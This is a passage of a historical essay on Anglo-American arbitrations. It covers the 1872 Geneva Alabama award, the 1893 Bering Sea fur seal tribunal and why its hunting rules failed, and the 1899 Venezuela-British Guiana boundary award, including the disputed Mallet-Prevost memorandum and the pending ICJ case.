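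The declaration worked because the arbitrators did not first decide whether they had jurisdiction over the claims, as a court normally would before considering their merits. If they had ruled that they had jurisdiction, Britain might have walked out. If they had ruled that they had none, Grant would have had to explain why he had made the claims. The declaration allowed Grant to say that the tribunal had disposed of the claims, and the British to say that they had never submitted them to arbitration.

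Park regards the declaration as a jurisdictional ruling in practice and counts the case as a precedent for arbitrators deciding the limits of their own authority. That reading seems generous, because the arbitrators carefully avoided the question on which the Jay Treaty commissioners had split. The episode is better evidence that arbitrators sometimes need to act diplomatically.

### The award

The direct claims remained. The American summary printed in The London Gazette put losses from the three main raiders at $14.8 million, or about $25 million with interest at 7 percent. The arbitrators read out their decision in Geneva's city hall on September 14, 1872. The full text is in The Gazette and in *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*.

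| Question | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Britain responsible | 5–0 |
| *Florida* | Britain responsible | 4–1 |
| *Shenandoah*, before it reached Melbourne | Not responsible | 5–0 |
| *Shenandoah*, after it reached Melbourne | Responsible | 3–2 |
| Four smaller vessels serving the *Alabama* and *Florida* | Same result as the main ship | 5–0 |
| *Retribution* | Not responsible | 3–2 |
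| *Georgia*, *Sumter*, *Nashville*, *Tallahassee* and *Chickamauga* | Not responsible | 5–0 |
| Five other vessels | Excluded for lack of evidence | 5–0 |
| Navy's costs of chasing the raiders | No compensation | 3–2 |
| Prospective earnings | No compensation | 5–0 |
| Total of $15.5 million in gold | Britain to pay | 4–1 |

The national members sometimes voted against their own countries. Cockburn found against Britain on the *Alabama*, and Adams joined in clearing Britain over five other raiders. The closest important vote was on the *Shenandoah*, which Britain lost by one vote even though Itajubá sided with Cockburn. British lawyers had argued that it would be dangerous to hold a neutral liable for everything a ship later captured just because forty men had slipped aboard the night it left Melbourne. Almost a quarter of the claimed principal depended on the vote.

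Much of the case depended on the meaning of "due diligence". Britain had argued for the ordinary care that governments take in their own affairs. The Americans wanted the standard to rise with the harm negligence could cause, and the arbitrators essentially agreed. They held that a neutral must take care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. A few raiders could ruin a merchant fleet, so Britain had owed the Union a great deal of care.

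Britain was liable for its own failure to prevent the Laird yard's actions after repeated warnings, not for the actions themselves. It could not plead that its laws were too weak to let it act, because each state was responsible for having adequate laws. The judge's decision to release the *Oreto* at Nassau did not protect Britain either, and the *Alabama*'s illegal origin still counted after the Confederacy commissioned it as a warship. The arbitrators were more lenient about coal, ruling that supplying it to a raider broke the rules only in special circumstances of time, person or place.

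The principle that a government must take reasonable steps against dangerous private acts is persuasive. The requirement that its effort be in "exact proportion" to the risk is less persuasive, because the arbitrators did not explain how to measure either. Governments evidently found the standard too demanding. The 1907 Hague convention on naval neutrality kept much of the first rule but replaced due diligence with a government's duty to use "the means at its disposal".

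Cockburn refused to sign the award and submitted a dissent of about 250 pages. He began by stressing that Britain had never accepted the three rules as existing law. He disputed the total awarded, and he accused the American side of confused thinking, misrepresentation of facts, and ignorance of law and history. He still urged the British public to accept the result because the country had freely agreed to abide by it.

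He may have been right about the total. The treaty allowed the tribunal either to award a single sum or to leave each claim to a board of assessors, and the tribunal chose the single sum. When an American court later divided the money among the shipowners and other victims, it found only about $9.3 million of valid claims, including interest. Congress eventually used the surplus to pay people whose claims the tribunal had rejected, including merchants who had paid higher insurance premiums.

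Britain had twelve months to pay. According to a note reproduced by Project Runeberg, Fish received £3,196,874 on September 9, 1873, five days before the deadline.

### What the other tribunals decided

The Treaty of Washington set up several other proceedings, and Britain lost one of these too. An 1846 treaty had run the Pacific boundary through the channel between Vancouver Island and the mainland, without making clear which channel it meant. The choice determined who owned the San Juan Islands, where the two countries had nearly fought in 1859 after an American settler shot a British-owned pig. The two governments asked the German emperor to decide which of their claims better fitted the treaty. In effect this ruled out a compromise line like the one that had caused the Dutch king's 1831 award to fail. In October 1872 the emperor chose the American line, and Britain gave up the islands.

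Two other commissions ruled in favor of Britain and its subjects. In 1873, a three-member commission on other Civil War claims rejected every American claim and ordered the United States to pay British subjects $1,929,819. Another commission met at Halifax, Nova Scotia, to value the fishing rights that the two sides had exchanged under the treaty. Britain argued that its side had given more than it received, and in 1877 the commission awarded Britain $5.5 million.

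| Proceeding | Payer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva tribunal, 1872 | Britain | $15,500,000 |
| Civil War claims commission, 1873 | United States | $1,929,819 |
| Halifax commission, 1877 | United States | $5,500,000 |

The United States thus paid back almost half of what it had won at Geneva. The Halifax award caused anger in Washington. The American commissioner dissented and questioned whether the other two could decide without him. He had some basis for this, because the treaty provided for majority decisions at Geneva and in the Civil War claims commission but had no such provision for Halifax. The United States still paid in 1878, although it ended the fishing arrangement in 1885, as the treaty allowed.

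Canada also wanted compensation for raids by the Fenians, Irish nationalists who had attacked it from American soil. The treaty gave it none, so Britain guaranteed a Canadian loan to make up for this.

### Did arbitration prevent a war?

Park argues that the arbitration averted war between Britain and the United States, and peace campaigners at the time treated it as a model for preventing wars elsewhere. His evidence is mainly the talk of annexing Canada and Canada's weak defenses. Both were real, but they are better evidence that the United States could have attacked than that it was about to.

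The timing is evidence against his argument. The United States was best placed to fight in 1865, when it had about a million men under arms and Russell was refusing arbitration outright. But it sent most of those men home, and by 1871 its army numbered about 30,000, its treasury needed to borrow in London, and the senator who had made the most extreme demands had lost his post. The two governments decided to settle before any arbitrator was appointed. They negotiated a treaty in which Britain expressed regret and accepted rules that made it likely to lose over the *Alabama*, leaving the tribunal mostly to decide how much Britain would pay.

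Both governments wanted a settlement, but that was not enough to get one. They signed a convention in 1869, and it failed. The indirect claims then almost destroyed the treaty of 1871, even though both cabinets wanted to save it. Without a tribunal, British ministers would have had to propose a sum themselves and defend it in Parliament as compensation for their own negligence, while Grant would have had to explain why he had accepted a tiny fraction of Sumner's $2 billion. The arbitrators spared them this by deciding the amount. If the arbitration had collapsed in June 1872, the most likely result would have been an open grievance rather than war. That grievance would have become dangerous the next time Britain was at war and someone wanted to buy a fast ship in New York to use against it.

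## What happened when arbitrators wrote the rules for hunting fur seals?

The Geneva tribunal judged past conduct by rules that Britain and the United States had written for it. In 1892 they agreed to use a similar tribunal for a dispute over fur seals in the Bering Sea, between Alaska and Siberia, and this time they also asked the arbitrators to write rules for hunting. In August 1893 the tribunal, sitting in Paris, rejected the American claim to control hunting on the high seas, and both governments accepted that ruling. But its hunting rules failed. In the first season under them, crews killed more of the Alaskan seals at sea than in any earlier year on record, and in 1911 four governments replaced the rules with a ban.

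### Hunters on land and at sea

The United States acquired the Pribilof Islands from Russia in 1867, with the rest of Alaska. Most of the world's northern fur seals came ashore there each summer to breed. From 1870 the US Treasury leased the hunting rights on the islands to a company, which was allowed to kill only males. One bull mates with many females, so the company could take large numbers of young males without reducing births. It took about 100,000 a year until 1889.

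The seals spent about half the year at sea, and even in summer nursing mothers left their pups on land and swam out to feed. Crews in small sailing ships, most of them Canadian, shot them in the water, a practice called pelagic sealing. *Canadian Questions. Alaskan Fur Seals* (Anderson 1906), a history written for the US State Department, dates its start in the Bering Sea to 1883. The hunters killed both males and females. A nursing mother was often pregnant as well, so shooting her could also lead to the deaths of her unborn pup and the pup she had left on land.

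In August 1886 American revenue cutters, the armed ships of the customs service, began seizing Canadian sealing ships. The award's list of seizures, included in *Mr. Gresham to Mr. Bayard* (1893), shows fourteen in the Bering Sea by the end of 1889, all 15 to 115 miles from land. A country's control of the sea ordinarily ended three miles from shore, so Britain protested.

Britain and the United States nearly settled the matter themselves. In February 1888 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, agreed to a closed season in the Bering Sea from April 15 to November 1, which would have stopped almost all hunting there. Canada objected, and Britain would not sign without Canadian consent. In 1891 the two governments agreed to temporarily halt pelagic sealing on the American side of the Bering Sea and to limit the kill on the islands to 7,500 seals while they negotiated the terms of an arbitration.

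### Two jobs for one tribunal

The treaty of February 29, 1892, whose text is in the United Nations' *Award between the United States and the United Kingdom*, created a tribunal of seven that would decide everything by majority. President Harrison named John Harlan, a Supreme Court justice, and Senator John Morgan. Britain named Lord Hannen, a senior judge, and Sir John Thompson, Canada's minister of justice. The neutral members were Baron de Courcel of France, who presided, the Marquis Visconti Venosta of Italy, and Gregers Gram of Sweden-Norway.

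The arbitrators had to answer five questions about American rights in the Bering Sea. If their answers meant that the United States could not protect the seals without British consent, they also had to decide what regulations were "necessary" and which waters they should cover. These regulations could apply only outside each country's own territory, so the tribunal had no power over the killing on the islands.

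The governments could not agree to let the tribunal decide who was liable for the seized ships, so they asked it only to establish the facts and left liability to later negotiation.

### The falsified translations

The United States argued that Russia had controlled hunting in the Bering Sea and had transferred that control along with Alaska. Part of its evidence came from Russian documents. After delivering its printed case in September 1892, the American government discovered that the official who translated them had falsified some of the text. The false passages appeared to prove that Russia had prohibited killing seals in these waters for many years.

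The Americans notified the British agent, identified the false passages, and gave him and the arbitrators corrected translations. They then restated part of their argument in their counter-case, insisting that the main issue was the protection of the seals and not sovereignty over the sea. This was a sensible way to handle a fraud that could have wrecked the arbitration, but it made the historical claim look weak, and the American lawyers already doubted that they could win on that claim.

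Russia then weakened it further. In the spring of 1893, while the tribunal was sitting, Russia agreed to compensate Britain for sealers it had seized on its own side of the Bering Sea, and accepted a protected zone of only 30 miles around its seal islands. When Gresham complained, the Russian minister answered that the United States had refused to let Russia join the arbitration treaty, so Russia had to look after itself.

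### What the tribunal decided

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Russia exercise exclusive rights beyond its territorial waters between the treaties of 1824–25 and the sale of Alaska? | No | 6–1 |
| Did Britain ever accept a Russian claim to such rights over sealing? | No | 6–1 |
| Did "Pacific Ocean" in the 1825 treaty between Britain and Russia include the Bering Sea? | Yes | 7–0 |
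| Did all of Russia's rights east of the boundary pass to the United States? | Yes | 7–0 |
| Could the United States protect or own the seals more than three miles from shore? | No | 5–2 |

Morgan was the lone dissenter in the 6–1 votes, and Harlan joined him in dissent on the last question. The unanimous vote on the transfer of Russia's rights did not help the United States, because the tribunal had found that Russia had no exclusive rights beyond its territorial waters.

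The claim to own the seals was more original. The American lawyers argued that the seals were born on American soil, always returned to it, and survived only because the United States limited the killing there. In *Opinions of Mr Justice Harlan at the Conference in Paris*, Harlan considered two versions of the claim, one that the United States owned the herd and the other that it owned the industry on the islands and could defend that. It is easy to see why the majority rejected both, since a country that owned migratory animals wherever they swam could police foreign ships across an ocean.

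The tribunal then turned to the regulations. Britain and the United States had to:

- ban all seal hunting within 60 nautical miles of the Pribilof Islands;
- ban it from May 1 to July 31 on the high seas north of the 35th parallel, on the American side of the Pacific and the Bering Sea;
- allow only licensed sailing ships, which had to record the date, place, number and sex of their kills;
- forbid nets, guns and explosives, except for shotguns outside the Bering Sea during the open season.

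The rules exempted Indians who hunted from canoes off the coast in their traditional way. The rules had no expiry date. The two governments were to review them every five years but could change them only by agreement.

A majority approved each article, but only the three neutrals and Hannen supported the whole set. Harlan had proposed a declaration that the tribunal should allow no hunting at sea that would seriously endanger the herd. Only Morgan voted with him. The arbitrators also gave non-binding advice. They said that the herd was in a "critical condition" and that the governments should consider stopping all killing, on land and at sea, for one to three years. The United States offered to do so, but the British government does not appear to have replied.

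The agents of both governments agreed on a statement of facts about the seized ships, and the tribunal unanimously found it to be true. The United States eventually paid about $473,000, an amount set by a later claims commission. *Bering Sea Dispute*, a legal reference article, credits the Paris tribunal with awarding this sum, but the treaty had given the tribunal no authority to do so.

### More seals killed, and fewer left

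Four delegates from the United States, Britain and Canada, three of them scientists, met in 1897 to compare what they knew about the herd. Their joint statement, printed in Hamlin and Jordan's *Messrs. Hamlin and Jordan to Mr. Sherman* (1897), includes these figures:

| Year | Killed on land | Killed at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1882 | 99,812 | 15,551 |
| 1889 | 102,617 | 29,858 |
| 1891 | 12,040 | 59,568 |
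| 1893 | 7,396 | 30,812 |
| 1894, first season under the rules | 16,270 | 61,838 |
| 1895 | 14,846 | 56,291 |
| 1896 | 28,964 | 43,917 |
| 1897 (incomplete at sea) | 20,890 | 25,079 |

Judging the tribunal by the 1894 figure is slightly unfair. Anderson notes that Britain did not issue the order putting the rules into effect until July, when the closed season was nearly over. But the catch in 1895 was almost as high.

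The catch later fell, but there were also fewer seals to kill, so the fall doesn't show that the rules worked. The delegates estimated that the number of breeding females on the islands fell from about 160,000 in 1896 to about 130,000 in 1897. Pup counts, which they trusted more, fell by 9 to 12 percent on the breeding grounds counted in both years. They agreed that hunters were killing females faster than the herd could replace them.

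The British and Canadian delegates would not discuss an American proposal to call the regulations ineffective, because they believed their instructions did not cover regulations. All four delegates agreed that the herd had been shrinking since 1884 but was still far from extinction. The figures show that the rules failed in their stated purpose of protecting the herd, but they do not prove that the rules made matters worse, since the decline had begun before the rules. *The Northern Fur Seal*, by Baker, Wilke and Baltzo, puts the herd's low point at about 216,000 animals in 1911 and attributes the decline to mismanagement by Russia and the United States as well as hunting at sea.

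### Why the rules failed

The limits did not fit the seals' habits. Nine of the fourteen ships seized in the Bering Sea had been more than 60 miles from land, by the award's approximate distances, so much of the hunting already took place outside the new zone. Hunting in the Bering Sea opened on August 1, while mothers were still nursing. In 1896 a Canadian observer on the schooner *Dora Siewerd* found that 84 percent of its catch in the Bering Sea was female. If the ship obeyed the rules, as the delegates of 1897 thought the fleet generally did, it caught all these seals outside the zone and after the closed season. Until the end of April, crews could also shoot pregnant females on their way north along the Pacific coast.

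The ban on guns did not help much either. The rules allowed crews to hire Indian hunters, who were skilled with spears, and about 8,000 more seals were caught in the Bering Sea in 1894 than in 1891.

The tribunal had finished its work, and correcting these mistakes required British consent. In January 1895 the United States proposed closing the Bering Sea to sealers while a scientific commission studied the herd. Britain refused four months later because it saw no urgent danger and would not depart from an award "by which the two nations have solemnly bound themselves to abide". The award had given the Canadian sealers a legal position that Britain could defend by refusing to renegotiate. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, whose preamble warned that the seals faced extinction under the existing rules. The convention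 did not take effect because it required Britain to join, and Britain stayed out.

The rules also bound only two countries. In 1891, Britain's minister in Washington had warned that sealers could evade any regulations by "simply hoisting a flag" of a country outside the agreement. Secretary of State James Blaine thought this unlikely, mainly because European ports were so far away.

In Paris the neutral arbitrators first drafted rules for the whole North Pacific above the 35th parallel. Hannen objected that Russia and Japan would get protection for their own seals without giving anything in return, and de Courcel gave way. Russia and Japan then refused to join unless the rules covered their waters, and Britain never agreed to that. Japan promised to stop foreign ships from using its flag but left its own crews free to hunt. By 1906 Japanese sealers were working in the Bering Sea. Canadian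 and American crews took most of the record catch of 1894, so the Japanese sealers can hardly explain it, but they would have undermined even well-designed limits.

### The bargain of 1911

On July 7, 1911, the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*. It banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea in the North Pacific, and the three countries with breeding islands agreed to patrol the waters their herds used. In return, the United States promised Canada and Japan 15 percent each of the skins taken on the Pribilofs. Earlier that year it had offered Canada 20 percent, in a treaty with Britain printed in The New Zealand Gazette's *International Treaty Text*. Russia and Japan also agreed to share skins from their own smaller herds.

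Canada and Japan now earned more if the herd grew, and they did not have to pay for ships or crews. The United States gave up 30 percent of its skins, but in 1894 crews at sea had killed almost four times as many seals as the company had on land. The ban was easier to enforce than the Paris rules. A patrol did not have to measure a ship's distance from the islands or check its weapons, because any ship hunting seals was breaking the law. The four countries also agreed to keep skins taken at sea out of their markets, which made hunting under another country's flag less attractive.

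The arrangement lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941, and the herd recovered. In 1956, hunters on the Pribilofs took almost 96,000 young males, close to the catches of the 1880s.

The 1911 negotiators had an easier task in one respect, because Canada had much less to give up than in 1893. The delegates had reported in 1897 that the herd was already yielding little profit to anyone. Still, the Paris tribunal could not have ordered the same bargain, because it had no authority to make the United States share its skins and none over Japan or Russia.

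The tribunal had the power to ban British and American crews from hunting at sea altogether, if it thought that necessary. But the majority had just ruled that the hunting was lawful, and abolishing it in the same document without compensation would have been awkward. John Foster, the American agent, thought combining the two tasks had been a mistake. He believed the neutral arbitrators had felt free to reject the ownership claim because they expected to save the seals by regulation, and then found that they had to leave the sealers a profitable trade. Foster had just lost the case, so he had reason to prefer this explanation, but the regulations do look like such a compromise.

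The legal ruling needed no revision, since new catch figures could not change what Russia had claimed in 1825. The regulations, however, rested on a prediction of how seals and hunters would behave, which the arbitrators made a year before anyone could test it. A permanent commission that could change the limits every season might have worked better. But Britain would have had to agree to one in 1892, and Canada had already blocked the closed season of 1888.

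## Did the 1899 award settle the boundary between Venezuela and British Guiana?

The award settled the boundary for about sixty years. In October 1899 a tribunal in Paris gave Britain most of the land it disputed with Venezuela, and officials from both countries then marked the line on the ground. In 1962 Venezuela rejected the award, calling it a political deal. Guyana, which took over the British side of the border at independence in 1966, brought the question to the International Court of Justice in 2018. The court heard the main arguments in May 2026 and had not ruled by late November.

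### The Schomburgk line and the crisis of 1895

Britain acquired the colonies that became British Guiana from the Netherlands in 1814, but their western border was not settled. In the early 1840s the British government sent Robert Schomburgk, a Prussian-born explorer, to survey one. His line gave Britain the coast as far west as Point Barima, at the mouth of the Orinoco, the river that was Venezuela's main route into its interior. Venezuela protested, and Britain took down the posts he had put up there. Venezuela claimed all the land west of the Essequibo River, more than two-thirds of present-day Guyana.

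In 1850 the two governments agreed not to occupy the disputed land, but gold later drew settlers into it. Britain proclaimed the Schomburgk line as its border in 1886, and Venezuela broke off diplomatic relations the next year. Venezuela repeatedly asked for arbitration, but Britain would arbitrate only its claims to land west of the line, so it would have risked nothing that it considered properly its own.

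Venezuela was too weak to make Britain settle the dispute and looked to the United States for help. On July 20, 1895, Secretary of State Richard Olney sent the British government a note invoking the Monroe Doctrine, the US policy since 1823 of opposing new European colonization in the Americas. Olney argued that a European power that advanced a disputed frontier was acquiring territory in the Americas. He wrote that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent" and asked whether Britain would submit the whole dispute to arbitration.

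Lord Salisbury, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary, refused four months later. He replied that the Monroe Doctrine was not international law. He also would not let an arbitrator transfer British settlers to a country he considered politically unstable.

On December 17 President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to fund an American commission to find the true boundary. He said that once it had reported, the United States should resist by every means in its power any British attempt to take land that belonged to Venezuela. Congress quickly voted the money. Threatening war over a line that nobody had drawn yet was reckless, but it also meant that neither government had to act until the commission finished.

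### Why Britain agreed

In January 1896 the British cabinet decided to seek a settlement, partly because Britain had more dangerous rivals than the United States. It still would not risk losing the settled districts in arbitration. Olney and the British ambassador, Sir Julian Pauncefote, spent much of the year trying to meet that objection. They agreed to put the whole territory before a tribunal, as Venezuela had asked, but to add a rule that fifty years of possession gave good title to land.

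This rule let Britain accept arbitration without abandoning its main reason for refusing it. In *The Trail Of Diplomacy*, the Guyanese diplomat Ishmael (1998) dates the Anglo-American agreement on the terms to November 12, 1896. Two months later the two governments signed a general arbitration treaty, but the US Senate rejected it.

Venezuela had not taken part in these talks, and many people in Caracas were angry about the terms. Venezuela's government won one change, which let its president name one of the two arbitrators on Venezuela's side. The American and British negotiators had wanted the justices of the US Supreme Court to name both. Venezuela signed the treaty with Britain in Washington on February 2, 1897.

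### The tribunal and its rules

The treaty provided for five jurists. The text published by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry, names Lord Herschell and Sir Richard Henn Collins as the British members. Herschell died before the hearings, and Lord Russell of Killowen replaced him.

| Arbitrator | Position | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Russell of Killowen | Lord chief justice of England | British side |
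| Sir Richard Henn Collins | English judge | British side |
| Melville Fuller | Chief justice of the United States | President of Venezuela |
| David Brewer | US Supreme Court justice | Justices of the US Supreme Court |
| Friedrich Martens | Russian jurist and diplomat | The other four arbitrators |

Britain thus had two of its own judges on the tribunal, while Venezuela had none. Fuller and Brewer did not answer to Venezuela, but they were not neutral in the ordinary sense either. Their government had demanded the arbitration, and Brewer had chaired Cleveland's boundary commission. If the British and American judges disagreed, Martens would decide.

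*Guyana's Western Border* reproduces the articles that told the arbitrators what to decide. They had to establish which territories the Netherlands and Spain had owned, or could lawfully have claimed, when Britain acquired its colony, and then determine the boundary. They also had to follow three rules:

- possession for fifty years gave good title, and the tribunal could count exclusive political control of a district as possession, even without settlement;
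- the tribunal could recognize any other claim that was valid under international law;
- where one country's people occupied land that turned out to belong to the other, the tribunal could give that occupation whatever effect it thought reason, justice and the equities of the case required.

The first rule, though the most famous, was not enough for Britain to win the case. Fifty years before the treaty was 1847, and many of the settlers in the interior had come for gold long after that, so for much of the territory Britain had to rely on evidence of Dutch control or of its own political authority. The third rule helped Britain with the more recent settlers and gave the arbitrators considerable discretion.

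Both governments agreed in the treaty to treat the result of the arbitration as a "full, perfect, and final settlement". The treaty required a written decision and let a majority make it, but did not require the arbitrators to give reasons.

### The award of October 3, 1899

The arbitrators heard counsel in Paris from June to late September. Venezuela's lawyers were also American. Benjamin Harrison, who as president had sent the fur-seal dispute to arbitration, led the team, which included Severo Mallet-Prevost, a younger lawyer who had been secretary of Cleveland's commission.

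The tribunal heard more than fifty sessions of argument, then decided in less than a week. All five arbitrators signed the award, which described the boundary from river to river but gave no explanation.

According to the ICJ's *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899 (Guyana v. Venezuela)* (2023), the tribunal gave Venezuela the whole mouth of the Orinoco and the land on both sides of it, and gave Britain the land to the east, as far as the Essequibo. The boundary mostly followed Schomburgk's line but departed from it in Venezuela's favor in two places, one at the coast and one inland. By the usual estimate, Britain received about nine-tenths of the disputed land.

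That fraction makes the result look more one-sided than it seemed at the time. Venezuela won the river mouth, which mattered more to its trade and security than any other part of the territory. Britain also lost its claims to goldfields west of the Schomburgk line. In December 1899 President William McKinley told Congress that the decision appeared equally satisfactory to both parties. Venezuelans who had expected a border on the Essequibo had reason to disagree.

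From November 1900 to June 1904, a joint commission marked the boundary. On January 10, 1905, the British and Venezuelan commissioners produced an official map and signed an agreement accepting the coordinates. For decades afterwards, Venezuela treated the border as settled, and its officials described it as *chose jugée*, a matter already decided.

### The Mallet-Prevost memorandum

In February 1944 Mallet-Prevost, by then an old man, dictated an account of the arbitration to his law partner, Otto Schoenrich, who was to publish it only after his death. Mallet-Prevost died in December 1948, and Schoenrich published the memorandum in the *American Journal of International Law* in July 1949.

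Mallet-Prevost recalled Russell saying at a London dinner before the hearings that arbitrators should consider international policy as well as law. Collins had seemed more open than Russell to Venezuela's case. But according to the memorandum, the two British arbitrators took Martens with them to England during a recess, and Collins's attitude had changed when they returned.

After the lawyers had finished, Brewer sent for Mallet-Prevost and told him that Martens had offered the two American arbitrators a choice. If they accepted a line that gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco and some land inland, the award would be unanimous. If they refused, Martens would vote with the British for a line much worse for Venezuela, which would also lose the river mouth. Mallet-Prevost told Harrison, who was furious but decided that Venezuela had to keep the mouth of the Orinoco. Fuller and Brewer accepted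 the line.

Mallet-Prevost concluded from this that Britain and Russia had made a deal, and that Martens had carried out Russia's part. He did not claim to have seen an agreement or heard anyone admit to one.

The memorandum therefore makes two claims, and the evidence for them is very different. The first, that Martens used his deciding vote to push the Americans into a compromise, is quite believable. Soon after the award, Brewer said publicly that each arbitrator would have drawn a different line and that they had settled on one between their views. The award also looks like the product of bargaining, since it gave Venezuela the place it cared about most and Britain most of the rest.

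The second claim is that the two governments had arranged the result. The best evidence for it is a private letter that Mallet-Prevost wrote in October 1899 to George Lincoln Burr, a historian who had worked for Cleveland's commission. He told Burr that considerations outside the case had probably influenced the Russian arbitrator. The letter shows that he did not invent his suspicion in old age, but the word "probably" suggests that he was guessing even three weeks after the award.

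The memorandum is doubtful for other reasons too. Mallet-Prevost had been counsel for the side that lost most of the land, and Venezuela had decorated him shortly before he dictated it. He put the end of the lawyers' speeches in August or early September, but they ended on September 27. That is a small mistake for a man remembering events 45 years earlier, but it is a reason not to trust his memory of exact conversations. Nobody has identified what Russia received in return. Britain and Russia did settle a quarrel over Chinese railways in April 1899, but that was before the hearings began, and no known document connects it to Venezuela.

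Historians have disagreed about the memorandum since it appeared. Schoenrich believed it. Clifton Child, replying in the same journal in 1950, used British official papers to argue that there had been no deal. Guyana (2022) annexed both articles to its written case at the ICJ. The Venezuelan Jesuit historians Hermann González Oropeza and Pablo Ojer later searched the British archives for their government and concluded that the award was void. Later writers such as R. A. Humphreys and Cedric Joseph were more sceptical that there had been a conspiracy.

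The available evidence suggests that the arbitrators probably bargained with one another, but that Britain and Russia probably did not. Even a bargain among the arbitrators would be awkward for Guyana, because the treaty required the tribunal to find a boundary under agreed rules, not to trade territory for signatures. But five judges who start with different views of weak historical evidence usually have to compromise if they want a unanimous decision. Compromise alone would hardly make an award void, because few unanimous awards would then be valid.

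### What each government argues

According to the ICJ, Venezuela's foreign minister, Marcos Falcón Briceño, told a United Nations committee in 1962 that the tribunal's British members had acted "as advocates rather than as judges". Britain rejected the charge the next day and said the award had finally settled the boundary. Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made essentially the same argument as Britain had in its October 2026 statement, *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899*.

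| Issue | Venezuela's argument | Guyana's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty of 1897 | Britain and the United States negotiated it over Venezuela's head | Venezuela signed it and promised to accept the result as final |
| The decision | A political compromise that ignored the agreed rules | A unanimous award after long hearings |
| Lack of reasons | The tribunal did not do the legal work the treaty required | Neither the treaty nor the law of 1899 required reasons |
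| Marking the border | Venezuela took part under pressure, because Britain was ready to mark the line alone | Venezuela helped mark the line and signed the agreement of 1905 |
| Waiting until 1962 | The evidence of a deal came out only after 1949 | Venezuela changed its position when Guyana was about to become independent |

Venezuela also argues that the tribunal exceeded its powers by opening two rivers near the border to merchant ships of all nations, which nobody had asked it to do. It accuses Britain of relying on altered maps.

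Guyana's argument from conduct is strong. The ICJ held Nicaragua to the king of Spain's award partly because of Nicaragua's conduct over several years, and Venezuela accepted the Paris award for much longer. Venezuela answers that a state cannot accept a defect it does not know about, and that in 1899 it was in a civil war and could not resist Britain.

That answer is reasonable for the alleged deal but much weaker for the other complaints. It was clear from the 1897 treaty that no Venezuelan would sit on the tribunal, and from the award that the tribunal had given no reasons and had included a rule about shipping. Venezuela could have objected then, as the United States did to the Dutch king's award.

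The timing does not show why Venezuela rejected the award. Venezuela complained about it at inter-American meetings in the 1950s, before Guyana was close to independence, but rejected it outright only when a small new state was about to replace Britain across the border. New evidence and a weaker opponent could both have influenced the decision.

### The missing reasons and the missing Venezuelan

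The lack of reasons was not obviously a legal defect in 1899. The International Law Commission's list of grounds for nullity includes it, but the older list in the *Britannica* does not. But practice was changing. In July 1899, during the Paris hearings, the first Hague conference adopted rules that required arbitrators to give reasons. Martens was also a leading figure at that conference. The new rules did not apply to the Paris tribunal, but its members almost certainly knew that governments were coming to expect an explanation.

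Stating reasons might not have helped the award in the short term. The Dutch king's explanation of his boundary line had given the Americans grounds to reject the line. Five arbitrators who disagreed about the evidence might never have agreed on an opinion, so leaving out the reasons probably made it easier for all of them to sign.

The award did not explain which districts the Dutch had controlled or where Britain had satisfied the fifty-year rule. This became a problem later, because readers had no legal argument to weigh against Mallet-Prevost's story and could not tell from the award whether the line was based on evidence or on a threat. Defenders of the award have to rely on how Venezuela behaved afterwards, since the tribunal published no findings they could cite.

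The absence of a Venezuelan arbitrator made this worse. A national member gives the losing government someone who took part in the deliberations, as Cockburn did at Geneva. Venezuela had nobody who could explain the result or vouch for it. Its government learned about the deliberations half a century later from an American lawyer, who said he had heard the account from an American judge.

A Venezuelan member might not have changed the line, because he would still have been one of two on his side and Martens would still have had the deciding vote. But he might well have refused to sign, and the award would then not have been unanimous. His dissent would have put Venezuela's objections on record in 1899, while all the witnesses were alive, and made it harder for Venezuela to say later that it had been deceived or for Britain to say that Venezuela had been content.

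### The case before the International Court of Justice

Experts from both sides examined the British and Venezuelan archives from 1963 to 1965 and came to opposite conclusions. On February 17, 1966, Britain and Venezuela signed the Geneva Agreement in consultation with British Guiana, which joined the agreement after becoming independent as Guyana that May. The agreement set up a mixed commission to seek a practical settlement. Despite its name, the commission was a negotiating body, not a tribunal. If it failed, Guyana and Venezuela had to choose another peaceful method, and if they could not agree on one, the choice could pass to the secretary-general of the United Nations.

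The commission ended in 1970 without a solution. The two governments then suspended the process for twelve years. From 1990 to 2017, representatives of the secretary-general tried and failed to help them reach agreement. In January 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres chose the ICJ, and on March 29 Guyana asked it to declare the award valid.

Venezuela replied that it had never consented to the court's jurisdiction and at first refused to take part. The ICJ's *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* (2020) rejected this argument by twelve votes to four. The majority held that the two countries had consented in 1966, when they let the secretary-general choose how to settle the dispute. Otherwise, either one could have blocked a settlement forever by refusing to consent again. A similar weakness had stopped the Jay Treaty's debts commission.

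The court accepted jurisdiction over the award's validity and the related question of the land boundary. It unanimously refused to consider claims about events after the Geneva Agreement, including Guyana's complaint that Venezuela had occupied the eastern half of Ankoko Island.

Venezuela came before the court in 2022 and argued that it could not judge British conduct unless Britain was a party to the case. In April 2023 the court rejected this argument by fourteen votes to one, and the only dissenter was the judge Venezuela had chosen. The court reasoned that Britain had known about the accusations when it signed the Geneva Agreement and had still accepted a process in which it would play no part. That December the court ordered Venezuela not to disturb Guyana's control of the territory while the case continued. Two days later the Venezuelan government held a referendum. Official results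 showed overwhelming support for Venezuela's claim and for rejecting the court's jurisdiction.

The stakes have grown since 1899. World Oil's *Offshore oil dispute drives Venezuela-Guyana case at International Court* (2026) describes offshore oil developments led by ExxonMobil as central to the dispute. The court is deciding only the land boundary, but where that boundary meets the coast affects which country can claim the seabed beyond it.

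Venezuela took part in the hearings on the award's validity, which ran from May 4 to 11, 2026. But in September its foreign minister said that the country would not obey any decision, according to *Venezuela no acatará ninguna decisión de la CIJ sobre la Guayana Esequiba* (Guárate, 2026). *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that in a November statement Delcy Rodríguez, the acting president, likewise refused to recognize the court or any ruling, called the award fraudulent, and demanded direct negotiations under the Geneva Agreement.

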